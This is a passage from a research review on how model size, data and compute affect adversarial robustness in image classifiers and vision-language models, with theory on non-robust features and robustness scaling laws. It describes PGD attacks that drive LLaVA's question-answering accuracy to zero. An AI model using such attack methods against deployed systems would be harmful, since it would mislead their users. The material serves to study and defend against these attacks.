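Making the model fourteen times larger cut failures under fixed masks by almost two thirds but did not improve resistance to PGD. Belousov and colleagues conclude that larger capacity alone offers no protection.

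That is slightly too strong. All three models score at or near the minimum, so the test cannot show whether the largest needs a somewhat bigger change than the smallest. The result is therefore compatible with the rise in tolerance that Linsley and colleagues found, although such a difference would not matter to an attacker with a budget of 3/255. The test did not include DINOv2-G, the most robust model in the fixed-change study.

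Size did help when Belousov and colleagues dithered the images before passing them to the models. Dithering reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels, which disrupts the attacker's pattern. With three levels, the retrieval score under SIA recovered to 72.03 for the small model and 88.85 for the large one. But the attacker did not know about the dithering, so the large model again only had to withstand a change that was not designed to defeat the whole system.

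The paper does include an attack that anticipates the dithering, but only for the small model. It lowered classification accuracy from 79.55% to 77.33% when the defence combined three-level dithering with blur. This figure is doubtful because several settings of the informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one. One variant was so badly optimised that it left the undefended model with 91.61% accuracy, compared with 0.39% under the plain attack. As described, the informed attack also leaves out the blur, which an attacker could differentiate exactly.

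CLIP encoders resist attacks no better than DINOv2. Many vision-language models use a CLIP encoder to convert pictures into input for a language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, which connects a standard CLIP encoder to a language model with seven billion parameters. Without an attack, its accuracy on 500 pictures with questions from VQAv2 was 75.5%. An attack of 100 steps at 8/255, aimed at one accepted answer per question, lowered it to 26.3%. A stronger attack lowered it to zero by trying several accepted answers, then using higher numerical precision to attack the pictures the model still answered correctly about.

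Malik and colleagues also replaced the encoder with one of the same size that was adversarially trained on web-scale pictures and captions. Average accuracy over four sets of questions rose from 0% to 25.9% under the stronger attack and fell only from 54.5% to 51.9% without an attack. The original encoder evidently had enough parameters to resist the attack better, but ordinary training had not taught it to do so.

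Other research also finds that models that withstand image corruptions better don't always resist adversarial attacks better. According to the review of earlier work in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), self-supervised models, including DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, withstand image corruptions better than supervised ones, but self-supervised training did not make DINO safer against adversarial examples.

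Older comparisons disagree on the direction of the trend. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that, without adversarial training, robustness rose with model size up to a point and then fell. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool, the reverse of what Linsley and colleagues later found with newer networks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger size does not guarantee better robustness in language models. Since the trend changes direction with the choice of models and attacks, the effect is unlikely to be large.

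### A test that makes two models look robust

One white-box test seems to contradict the findings above. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B, a larger version of the model above, and on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. At 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy on 500 VQAv2 questions fell only from 87.4% to 79.0%, and Llama's from 42.8% to 33.0%.

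A weak attack and lenient scoring probably explain why LLaVA seemed almost immune when its language model had 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. PGD took 5 to 30 steps, depending on the budget, and an answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer or was part of one.

The results also fail two of the checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed. LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly at 255/255, a perturbation large enough to replace the entire picture, and Llama did better at 128/255 (37.4%) than at 8/255 (33.0%). With a margin of error of three to four points, chance could explain part of Llama's improvement but not LLaVA's score.

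Fox and colleagues suggest that Llama is more robust than LLaVA because it lost fewer points of accuracy at the largest attack budgets, and that its larger encoder and far larger training set may be the reason. At 8/255, however, Llama lost more points than LLaVA, even though its accuracy before the attack was much lower. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues attribute most of the gap between that figure and theirs to their own set-up, such as the prompt format. Their results are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and we can't tell from them which model is harder to attack. Fox and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked several open vision-language models with PGD and found that neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution improved robustness.

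### Patterns that are useful but fragile

A model can get better at recognising a dog behind a mask, or a dog in embroidery, and stay defenceless against a change of 3/255. This is partly because large training sets contain sketches, paintings and half-hidden objects, but no training set contains the changes that an attacker will later compute for that particular model. Zimmerli and colleagues found that more data helped most on ImageNet-R, and suggest that this is because large training sets include such images as sketches and paintings.

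A deeper explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that pictures contain patterns that really do predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. Take a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ that turns a picture into a number with an average of zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

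$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change $\delta$ for each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps a network classify unaltered pictures, but not ones an attacker has slightly changed. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it encourages networks to use such features, even though people may not see them.

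In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a network mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. It got 63.3% right, when guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, each class always received the label of the next class on the list, so anything visible in the picture pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The network must have learned something from the invisible changes that also helps it classify ordinary pictures.

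If adversarial examples exploit patterns that truly predict the label, scaling may not remove them. Such patterns only look more reliable as data accumulates, and a larger model can use more of them. More data would gradually remove adversarial examples if they were instead a symptom of overfitting.

A toy example, simplified from one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), shows how the two kinds of evidence can diverge. A picture with the label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, contains many weak patterns. Each pattern has the value $0.1\,y$ plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A model averages $d$ of them and answers with the sign of the average. Its accuracy is $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{d})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A small model uses 100 patterns and a large one uses 900.

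| Change to the patterns | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| Each moves up or down by 0.2 at random | 83.7% | 99.8% |
| Each moves by 0.2 towards the wrong answer | 15.9% | 0.1% |

The large model is better on clean inputs and under random changes, which mostly cancel out. It is worse under the deliberate change because the attacker has reversed every pattern, so the model now averages 900 wrong hints instead of 100. The example favors this result by leaving out robust patterns, such as the outline of the dog. A larger model might learn those better too, and whether size helped or hurt would then depend on which patterns the model relied on more.

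### Objections to the account

In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary pictures. The changes to these pictures exploit a quirk of one network and contain no useful pattern. Useful patterns therefore explain only some adversarial examples, and scale might still remove the ones that come from quirks.

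In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace trained a network only on pictures that another network had misclassified, using the wrong labels and no adversarial changes. It also scored well above chance on ordinary test pictures. A network's errors apparently let a second network recover some of what the first learned. Part of the 63.3% may therefore reflect what the first network had learned, which would make it weaker evidence that the small changes contain real features of cats.

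The self-supervised models pose a further problem for the explanation based on non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that these features lose most of their usefulness when a model learns without labels. If they were a basic property of the images, they should also help models trained in other ways. Yet DINOv2 learned without labels, and its accuracy collapses under PGD as completely as any classifier's, so its weakness probably has some other source.

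Malik and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the attack pushes the encoder's representation of an image into a region that real images never occupy. They found that random noise shifts the representations of attacked images much more than those of clean ones, and shifts them back towards the originals. Adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the attacked and original representations from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. This result does not rule out the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which an attack can add genuine features of another class. An image altered in that way might be expected to be about as stable under noise as an ordinary member of that class, but Malik and colleagues used attacks that aimed for any wrong answer, and these need not have added the features of any particular class.

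The main problem with applying this account to scale is that it isn't quantitative. It explains why ordinary training lets a large model depend on fragile patterns, but not how much the model will depend on them, so it is consistent with larger models tolerating attacks better, worse or equally well. An ordinarily trained network that became secure against adaptive attacks through size alone would count against the account, but none of the models tested here comes close.

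## Why would more parameters and more data be expected to help?

Ordinary training has not made large networks secure, but mathematical proofs suggest that a robust network needs more data and parameters than one that is merely accurate. These proofs rest on assumptions that real images only partly meet.

### Robust learning can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many examples a learner needs in a deliberately simple world. There are two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers:

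$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g .$$

Here $\theta$ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know. Its length is $\sqrt d$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The entries of $g$ are independent standard Gaussian noise, and the noise level $\sigma$ grows with the dimension as $c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. In high dimensions, the class can be determined from all the entries of $x$ together, although any single entry carries almost no information about it.

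One example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies it by its label to get the weights $w = yx$, then classifies each new input $x'$ as $\mathrm{sign}(w^\top x')$. In $w^\top x'$, the $\theta$ terms add up to $d$, while the noise in the training example and the new input contributes only about $\sigma^2\sqrt d = c^2 d$.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the correct class's score by ε times the summed sizes of the weights, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise and about $\sigma$ in size, so the attack removes about $\varepsilon\sigma d$. That exceeds the signal $d$ whenever $\varepsilon\sigma > 1$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the classifier becomes robust once

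$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} \lesssim 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 = c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows as the square root of the dimension, while one example is always enough for clean accuracy.

The gap can still be small in a particular case. When $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 5$, ε = 0.25 and every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, one example gives a clean accuracy above 99.9% and a robust accuracy just under 50%, but four examples bring robust accuracy above 99.9%. The theorem shows that the gap widens with dimension, but we can't use it to determine how wide the gap is for real images.

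A better learning method would not remove the need for more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any method with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples has an expected robust error close to one half, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. The proof treats $\theta$ as random. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is some vector $z$. When $n$ is small, every entry of $z$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can subtract $z$ from each input of class +1 and add it to each input of class −1. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, and no classifier can do better than chance. The attacker does not need to see the classifier.

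This result does not depend on the number of parameters. In the Gaussian setting, a linear classifier with $d$ weights is already as robust as possible, so a larger model trained on the same examples would be no more robust.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every entry is +1 or −1, much like the black and white pixels of a scanned digit. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust. Adding a similar step to networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, significantly reduced the data they needed for robustness. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many values.

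The main experiments used adversarial training on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack took significantly more training images than reaching it on clean pictures. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. One CIFAR-10 network with 87% clean accuracy classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images but generalized poorly to new ones, which points to a shortage of data.

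This is suggestive, but as Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge, real images may contain less noise than the Gaussian inputs, and a learner that starts with the right assumptions about images may need fewer training examples.

### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

The argument for more parameters uses a measure of smoothness. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

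$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x' .$$

If $L = 1$, a change to the picture with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 can move the output by at most 0.5.

For a classifier, such a limit can rule out every attack within a budget. Suppose the class scores, taken together as a vector, have Lipschitz constant $L$. An attack may raise one score while lowering another, so the gap between two scores can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,L$ times the length of the change. No attack within an ℓ2 budget of ε can change a correct answer if

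$$s_y - \max_{c \ne y} s_c > \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $s_y$ is the score of the correct class. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that pass this check, is a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, so it holds against adaptive attacks too.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. With one loss function, one such network had 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy. Changing one setting of the loss gave the same architecture 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. Both networks had the same Lipschitz limit, so the first network's scores must have been too close together for the guarantee to apply. A robust classifier needs large gaps between its scores as well as a small Lipschitz constant.

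### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy data smoothly takes a great many parameters, a result known as the universal law of robustness. As restated by Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, and in later work, it has these assumptions:

- The $n$ training examples are independent, and their $d$-dimensional inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of the input rarely strays far from its average. Gaussian inputs qualify, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and mixtures of such distributions.
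- The labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, which no function of the input can predict.
- The model has $p$ parameters of moderate size, and its output changes smoothly as they change.
- The model's mean squared error on the training labels is at most $\sigma^2 - \eta$, which is lower than any function could achieve on new data. It must therefore have memorised some of the noise.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the model's Lipschitz constant must then satisfy

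$$L \gtrsim \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The proof compares how unlikely a smooth function is to fit the noise by chance with how many functions the model can represent. By isoperimetry, the values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ on random inputs mostly stay within about $L/\sqrt d$ of their average, so the function is nearly constant in high dimensions. The chance that these small variations match the noise in $n$ labels well enough to lower the error by $\eta$ is at most about $e^{-\eta^2 nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise this well only if $p$ is at least about $\eta^2 nd/L^2$. Rearranging this gives the law.

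Fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as $n$ and $d$ grow takes about $nd$.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for networks of different sizes, leaving out $\eta$ and the unknown constants. The last column replaces 3,072 with 28, an estimate of CIFAR-10's effective dimension discussed below.

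| Parameters | √(nd/p) with d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) with d = 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.4 | 1.18 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.37 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 267 million | 0.76 | 0.07 |

The bottom row matches the size of a large WideResNet, a convolutional design that researchers often use for CIFAR-10. This network has far more than $nd$ parameters, yet ordinary training leaves it easy to attack. For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images of 150,528 values each, $nd$ is about 181 billion, over 60 times the number of parameters in the largest model that Zimmerli and colleagues tested.

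### Enough parameters do not make a network robust

The WideResNet does not contradict the law, under which having enough parameters is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient. With enough parameters a smooth fit may exist, but training still has to find it, and ordinary training favors a smooth fit no more than a jagged one. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, constructs a smooth fit for well-separated inputs in high dimensions, using a two-layer network with $2n$ neurons. The weights are chosen by hand, so the construction proves that a smooth fit exists, not that training would find it.

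$nd$ is also an unreliable threshold for real images, because they do not vary freely in all 3,072 dimensions. Prach and Lampert found that 16 directions account for about 72% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and they estimated an effective dimension of about 28 from the distances between images. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) suggest that the effective dimension is the one that matters for data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface. If so, $nd$ is only 1.4 million for CIFAR-10. Most modern image classifiers have more parameters than that, so a lack of parameters could not explain why they are easy to attack. An attacker can also move an image off the surface on which real images lie, and the assumptions about the data no longer help there.

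The units also matter, because inputs in the standard form of the law have a length of about 1. If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image typically lie about 0.25 from their average, the corresponding length is about 14. A Lipschitz constant of 1 in the law's units then means that the output changes by at most 1 when the image changes by 14, which is 28 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network can be far less smooth than this and still be robust at the usual budget, so it may need far fewer than $nd$ parameters.

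The bound is weaker still when the labels contain little noise, because $\eta$ cannot exceed the noise level $\sigma^2$. If the labels are +1 and −1 and 1% of them are wrong at random, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.04, so the bound is at most 4% of what it could be for purely random labels. If the input fully determines the label, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the law gives no bound.

The Lipschitz constant of the scores can also mislead, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies $L$ by ten without changing any answer. Von Berg and colleagues therefore proved a version of the law for answers, replacing $L$ with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Fitting noisy data while keeping this distance large again takes about $nd$ parameters. They report that the distance grew with network width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the law. But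 the distance is an average, so it has the same weakness as the tolerance that Linsley and colleagues measured.

A more basic gap is that the law concerns fitting the training data, while security depends on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust error on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows why smooth fitting does not close the gap. A smooth function that has memorised noisy labels has a low training loss even under small attacks, but its loss on new data cannot fall below the noise level. The paper's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, taken from Wu, Huang and Zhang's work on arbitrary data distributions, is of order $n^{1/d}$ for $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10 this is 1.004, compared with 1 for a single training example, so the bound hardly constrains the Lipschitz constant at that dimension.

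Other recent work relaxes the law's assumptions but doesn't make it a sufficient condition for robustness. Shmalo removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the limit is necessary with three layers by constructing networks with huge weights that violate the law. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to inputs that concentrate less tightly around their average than Gaussian ones.

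### When robust learning takes exponentially many examples

The number of examples needed can grow much faster than the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is trivial to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples.

Each input has $d$ entries. The first $d-1$ are +1 or −1 at random, and a secret rule $\phi$ assigns one of two classes to each of the $2^{d-1}$ possible combinations. The last entry is

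$$x_d = \delta\,\phi(x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}),$$

where $\delta$ is tiny. The sign of this entry gives away the class, so a learner that looks at nothing else gets every clean input right. An attacker with a budget of $\delta$ can set the entry to zero, and the learner then needs to know $\phi$. Someone who did know it could classify every input from the large entries alone and withstand any change smaller than 1.

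But each training example shows the rule for only one combination. With 50,000 examples, the proof uses 23 entries, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the learner can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is therefore at most 50.6%.

This is a worst case because the rule has no pattern, so seeing one combination gives no information about its neighbours, whereas pictures of dogs have a great deal in common. The theorem shows that even when a robust classifier exists (human vision, for instance) and an accurate one is easy to learn, it may be impossible to learn a robust one from a realistic amount of data.

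Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are enough. If some classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of size $\delta$ on inputs with $d$ dimensions, each between 0 and 1, then $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples suffice for 99% robust accuracy against changes half that size. The method gives each input the label of its nearest training example. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the formula gives a number with about 3,700 digits, so the guarantee has no practical use for images.

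### Does CIFAR-10 behave like the constructed problem?

CIFAR-10 seems to contain weak but informative signals like the last entry. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed the first 512 components, leaving about 2% of the variance, and an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly. These low-variance directions are an example of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

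The strongest components, at the opposite end of the spectrum, were much less useful for recognising new images. With only the first 16, an ordinary network fitted at least 99% of the training images but classified only 43% of the test images correctly. When the researchers combined those 16 with the faint components, leaving out everything in between, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% certified accuracy. As in the constructed problem, the features that were easy to learn were too faint to withstand an attack, and the strong ones did not generalise well.

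They then varied the amount of data, training on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measuring certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, less than a third of the RobustBench budget. To keep computation equal, they made proportionally more passes over smaller subsets. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points. Training for longer on a fixed set of images helped much less, and the gains flattened out.

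The steady gain per doubling may occur because a network does better on test images that lie close to a training image. With an effective dimension of 28, the distance to the nearest training image shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/28}$, so doubling the data reduces it by only 2.4%. Over a realistic range of dataset sizes, the improvement per doubling therefore looks almost constant.

The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy is capped at 100%. At the same rate, a further million images would raise a convolutional network's accuracy from the 62% it reached on the full dataset to about 84%. The best comparable network that Prach and Lampert cite reached 78.1% with a million extra generated images and a carefully designed training procedure. They also found that adding generated images eventually stopped helping their own networks if they kept the networks the same size.

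Capacity did not limit these networks on the original 50,000 images. One of them could certify almost every training image, even at an ℓ2 distance of 1, but did far worse on the test set. Schmidt and colleagues saw the same pattern with adversarial training. Gradient masking cannot explain the result here, because certification relies on a proof instead of an attack. Prach and Lampert still expect larger networks to help once there is far more data to fit.

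### What the theory predicts for experiments

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) combine the results of Schmidt and colleagues with work on smooth classifiers and conclude that robust training takes a lot of both data and parameters. This is a sensible guess about real networks, but no single theorem here proves it. More data even makes the law's bound harder to satisfy, because a network of fixed size has to be less smooth to memorise more noisy labels.

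The results suggest that more data and more parameters should help most when they increase together, and only if training rewards robustness. More parameters should do little once a network can fit its attacked training images. More data should keep improving robust accuracy after clean accuracy has levelled off, and should narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones, until there are too many training images for the network to fit. With ordinary training, neither will necessarily help, because relying on faint features remains the easiest way to be accurate.

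If a much larger network, or much longer training, closed most of the robustness gap on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, it would contradict this account by showing that a shortage of data is not the main obstacle. The theory is much less useful for predicting how quickly robustness should improve, because its data requirements range from the square root of the dimension to exponential in the dimension, and nobody has shown where natural images fall in that range.

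## How far do parameters, data and compute raise robustness in adversarial training?

Adversarial training optimizes robustness directly, so it is a natural test of the prediction that data and parameters help most when they grow together. The prediction holds up fairly well on CIFAR-10, where researchers have done most of this work. The best robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has risen from 44% to about 74%, and extra images have contributed more than extra parameters. But progress now takes enormous amounts of compute, and both groups that have fitted scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from model size, data or compute) conclude that scale alone will not solve the problem.

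### Where the thirty points came from

RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, 71.07% for one from *Robust Principles* (Peng and colleagues, 2023), and 73.71% for the current leader. Comparing entries that differ in only one or two respects gives a rough idea of how much each factor added.

Better training methods explain a large part of the rise. Mądry and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10, where the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic version. TRADES raised the same architecture's robust accuracy to 53.08%, and by 2022 further changes to the method had raised it to 58.04%. This was 14 points above the result from Mądry and colleagues, without adding parameters or using images beyond the original 50,000.

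The table shows what larger networks and more images added. The large network is a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 6 times the parameters, original images only | 56.26% | 57.61% |
| 7 times the parameters, with extra real images | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 7 times the parameters, with 100 million generated images | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| Extra real images, large network | 57.14% | 65.87% |
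| 100 million generated images, large network | 57.14% | 66.10% |
| Better generated images, large network | 66.10% | 70.69% |

The first four rows each compare two networks from the same paper. The last two rows each compare networks from different papers, so changes in the training method may account for some of the gain.

The larger network gained just over one point when trained on the original images and about three when trained with more images. This fits the evidence from Schmidt and colleagues that a shortage of examples, not of capacity, limits networks trained on the original images.

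*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) was the first to add extra training images, which were real but unlabelled. An ordinary network guesses their labels, and adversarial training treats the guesses as correct. The resulting network reached 59.53% robust accuracy, more than six points above the slightly larger TRADES network. Gowal and colleagues (2020) later trained the large network with and without extra images and found that they raised robust accuracy by almost nine points.

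Generated images worked just as well. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with 100 million images from a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling the ones it learned from. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with only 50 million images by using a better generator, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. Peng and colleagues added the last 0.4 points by changing the architecture.

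It is surprising that generated images help, because the generators learned from the same 50,000 photographs. RobustBench therefore counts these networks as using no extra data. In the Gaussian setting of Schmidt and colleagues, generating more examples this way could not make up for having too few to begin with, but on CIFAR-10 it helped a great deal. The best leaderboard entry without extra or generated images has 58.09% robust accuracy, more than 15 points below the leader. The original photographs evidently contained more useful information than earlier networks had extracted, and a shortage of real photographs was a smaller obstacle than one might expect from the theory.

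### What compute buys on its own

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much more robustness additional compute could bring. They adversarially trained 320 WideResNets, with 36 million to 266 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They varied the loss, the activation function, the number of PGD steps in each training attack (1 to 10), the length of training, and whether the training data included a million generated images.

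They measured compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. They split the range of compute into 19 intervals, took the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01},$$

where $C$ is the compute used in training. The fit has an R² of 0.76, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation among these networks. The constant 50.86 depends on the unit of compute, but the unit doesn't matter when we compare two amounts.

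Increasing compute tenfold multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, which would raise 70% to about 71.6%. It also raises the estimated carbon emissions of training almost ninefold.

Extending the formula much further is risky. It has no ceiling, so with enough compute it would give an accuracy above 100%. Its results also depend heavily on how the exponent is rounded. With an exponent of 0.01, going from 70% to 90% would take about 80 billion times the compute, but with 0.014, which also rounds to 0.01, it would take about 60 million times. Returns are poor in either case, but neither multiple is a reliable estimate.

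Small training details mattered more than compute. Debenedetti and colleagues followed one of Gowal and colleagues' recipes as closely as they could and checked their code and settings carefully. They got 59.92% robust accuracy, while the original paper reports 63.58%. By their formula, closing that gap with compute alone would take almost 400 times as much.

They also trained a model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings. Generated data, the loss function and the number of parameters were the most useful predictors. The choice of loss function and of weight averaging made a large difference when training used no generated images. Adding generated images made those choices matter less and network size matter more.

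### A law with separate terms for parameters and images

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) separately varied the number of parameters, the number of training images and the quality of those images. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, each network was trained on each image only once, so a larger training set meant more distinct images rather than more passes over the same ones.

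They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's internal responses to generated and real images. An FID of 0 means the statistics match exactly. Their seven sets of generated images had FIDs from 35.54, the worst, to 1.65.

With the fitted constants filled in, the loss of a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images is

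$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the network sees more images. The third is a floor that neither change can reduce. Lower-quality images raise this floor and also make the second term smaller, because adding more of them helps less.

$L$ is the TRADES loss on test images, which combines performance with and without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, to convert this loss into robust accuracy. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

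They fitted most of the constants on the best set of images and the two FID exponents on three others, then tested the formula on two held-out sets. It predicted the losses on those sets well. It did poorly on the worst images, which needed a more complicated formula in which extra images stop helping sooner.

### The cost of training

The compute needed for one training run is approximately

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D .$$

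For language models, the usual rule is $6ND$, with $D$ counted in tokens (words or parts of words). Two things explain the difference.

Adversarial training as done by Bartoldson and colleagues takes about nine times as much compute per image as ordinary training, mostly because of the attack. They measure compute in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of classifying an image once. Ordinary training takes about three per image, one to classify it and the equivalent of two to compute the gradients for the weights. Their adversarial training takes 27. The ten attack steps take 20, since each needs a forward pass and the equivalent of one more to compute the gradients for the pixels alone. The attack also needs one pass on the clean image, and the TRADES loss and its gradients take the remaining six.

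The other is that a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image. Working backwards from the figure of 7,822, we get an average of about 145 positions per weight, because 145 uses at two operations each, over 27 passes, come to roughly 7,800 operations.

For a given amount of compute, the formula gives the best split between parameters and images. When the generated images are good, the best number of parameters $N$ grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best number of images $D$ as compute to the power 0.52, so both should roughly triple with ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had found nearly the same split for language models. When the generated images are poor, it is better to put more of the compute into parameters. On the worst set, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images.

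The next table works out the formula for an FID of 1.65, assuming the best split at each level of compute.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Images | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 65 million | 200 million | 70.0% |
| 10²¹ | 200 million | 640 million | 73.3% |
| 10²² | 620 million | 2.1 billion | 75.7% |
| 10²⁵ | 18 billion | 70 billion | 80.2% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 83.7% |

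Each tenfold increase removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor, so the gains get steadily smaller.

### A small network beats a large one

All of Bartoldson and colleagues' fits implied that Wang and colleagues' 267-million-parameter network was too large for its compute budget and was trained on too few images. They tested this by using the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one, and takes less than a third as much compute to run.

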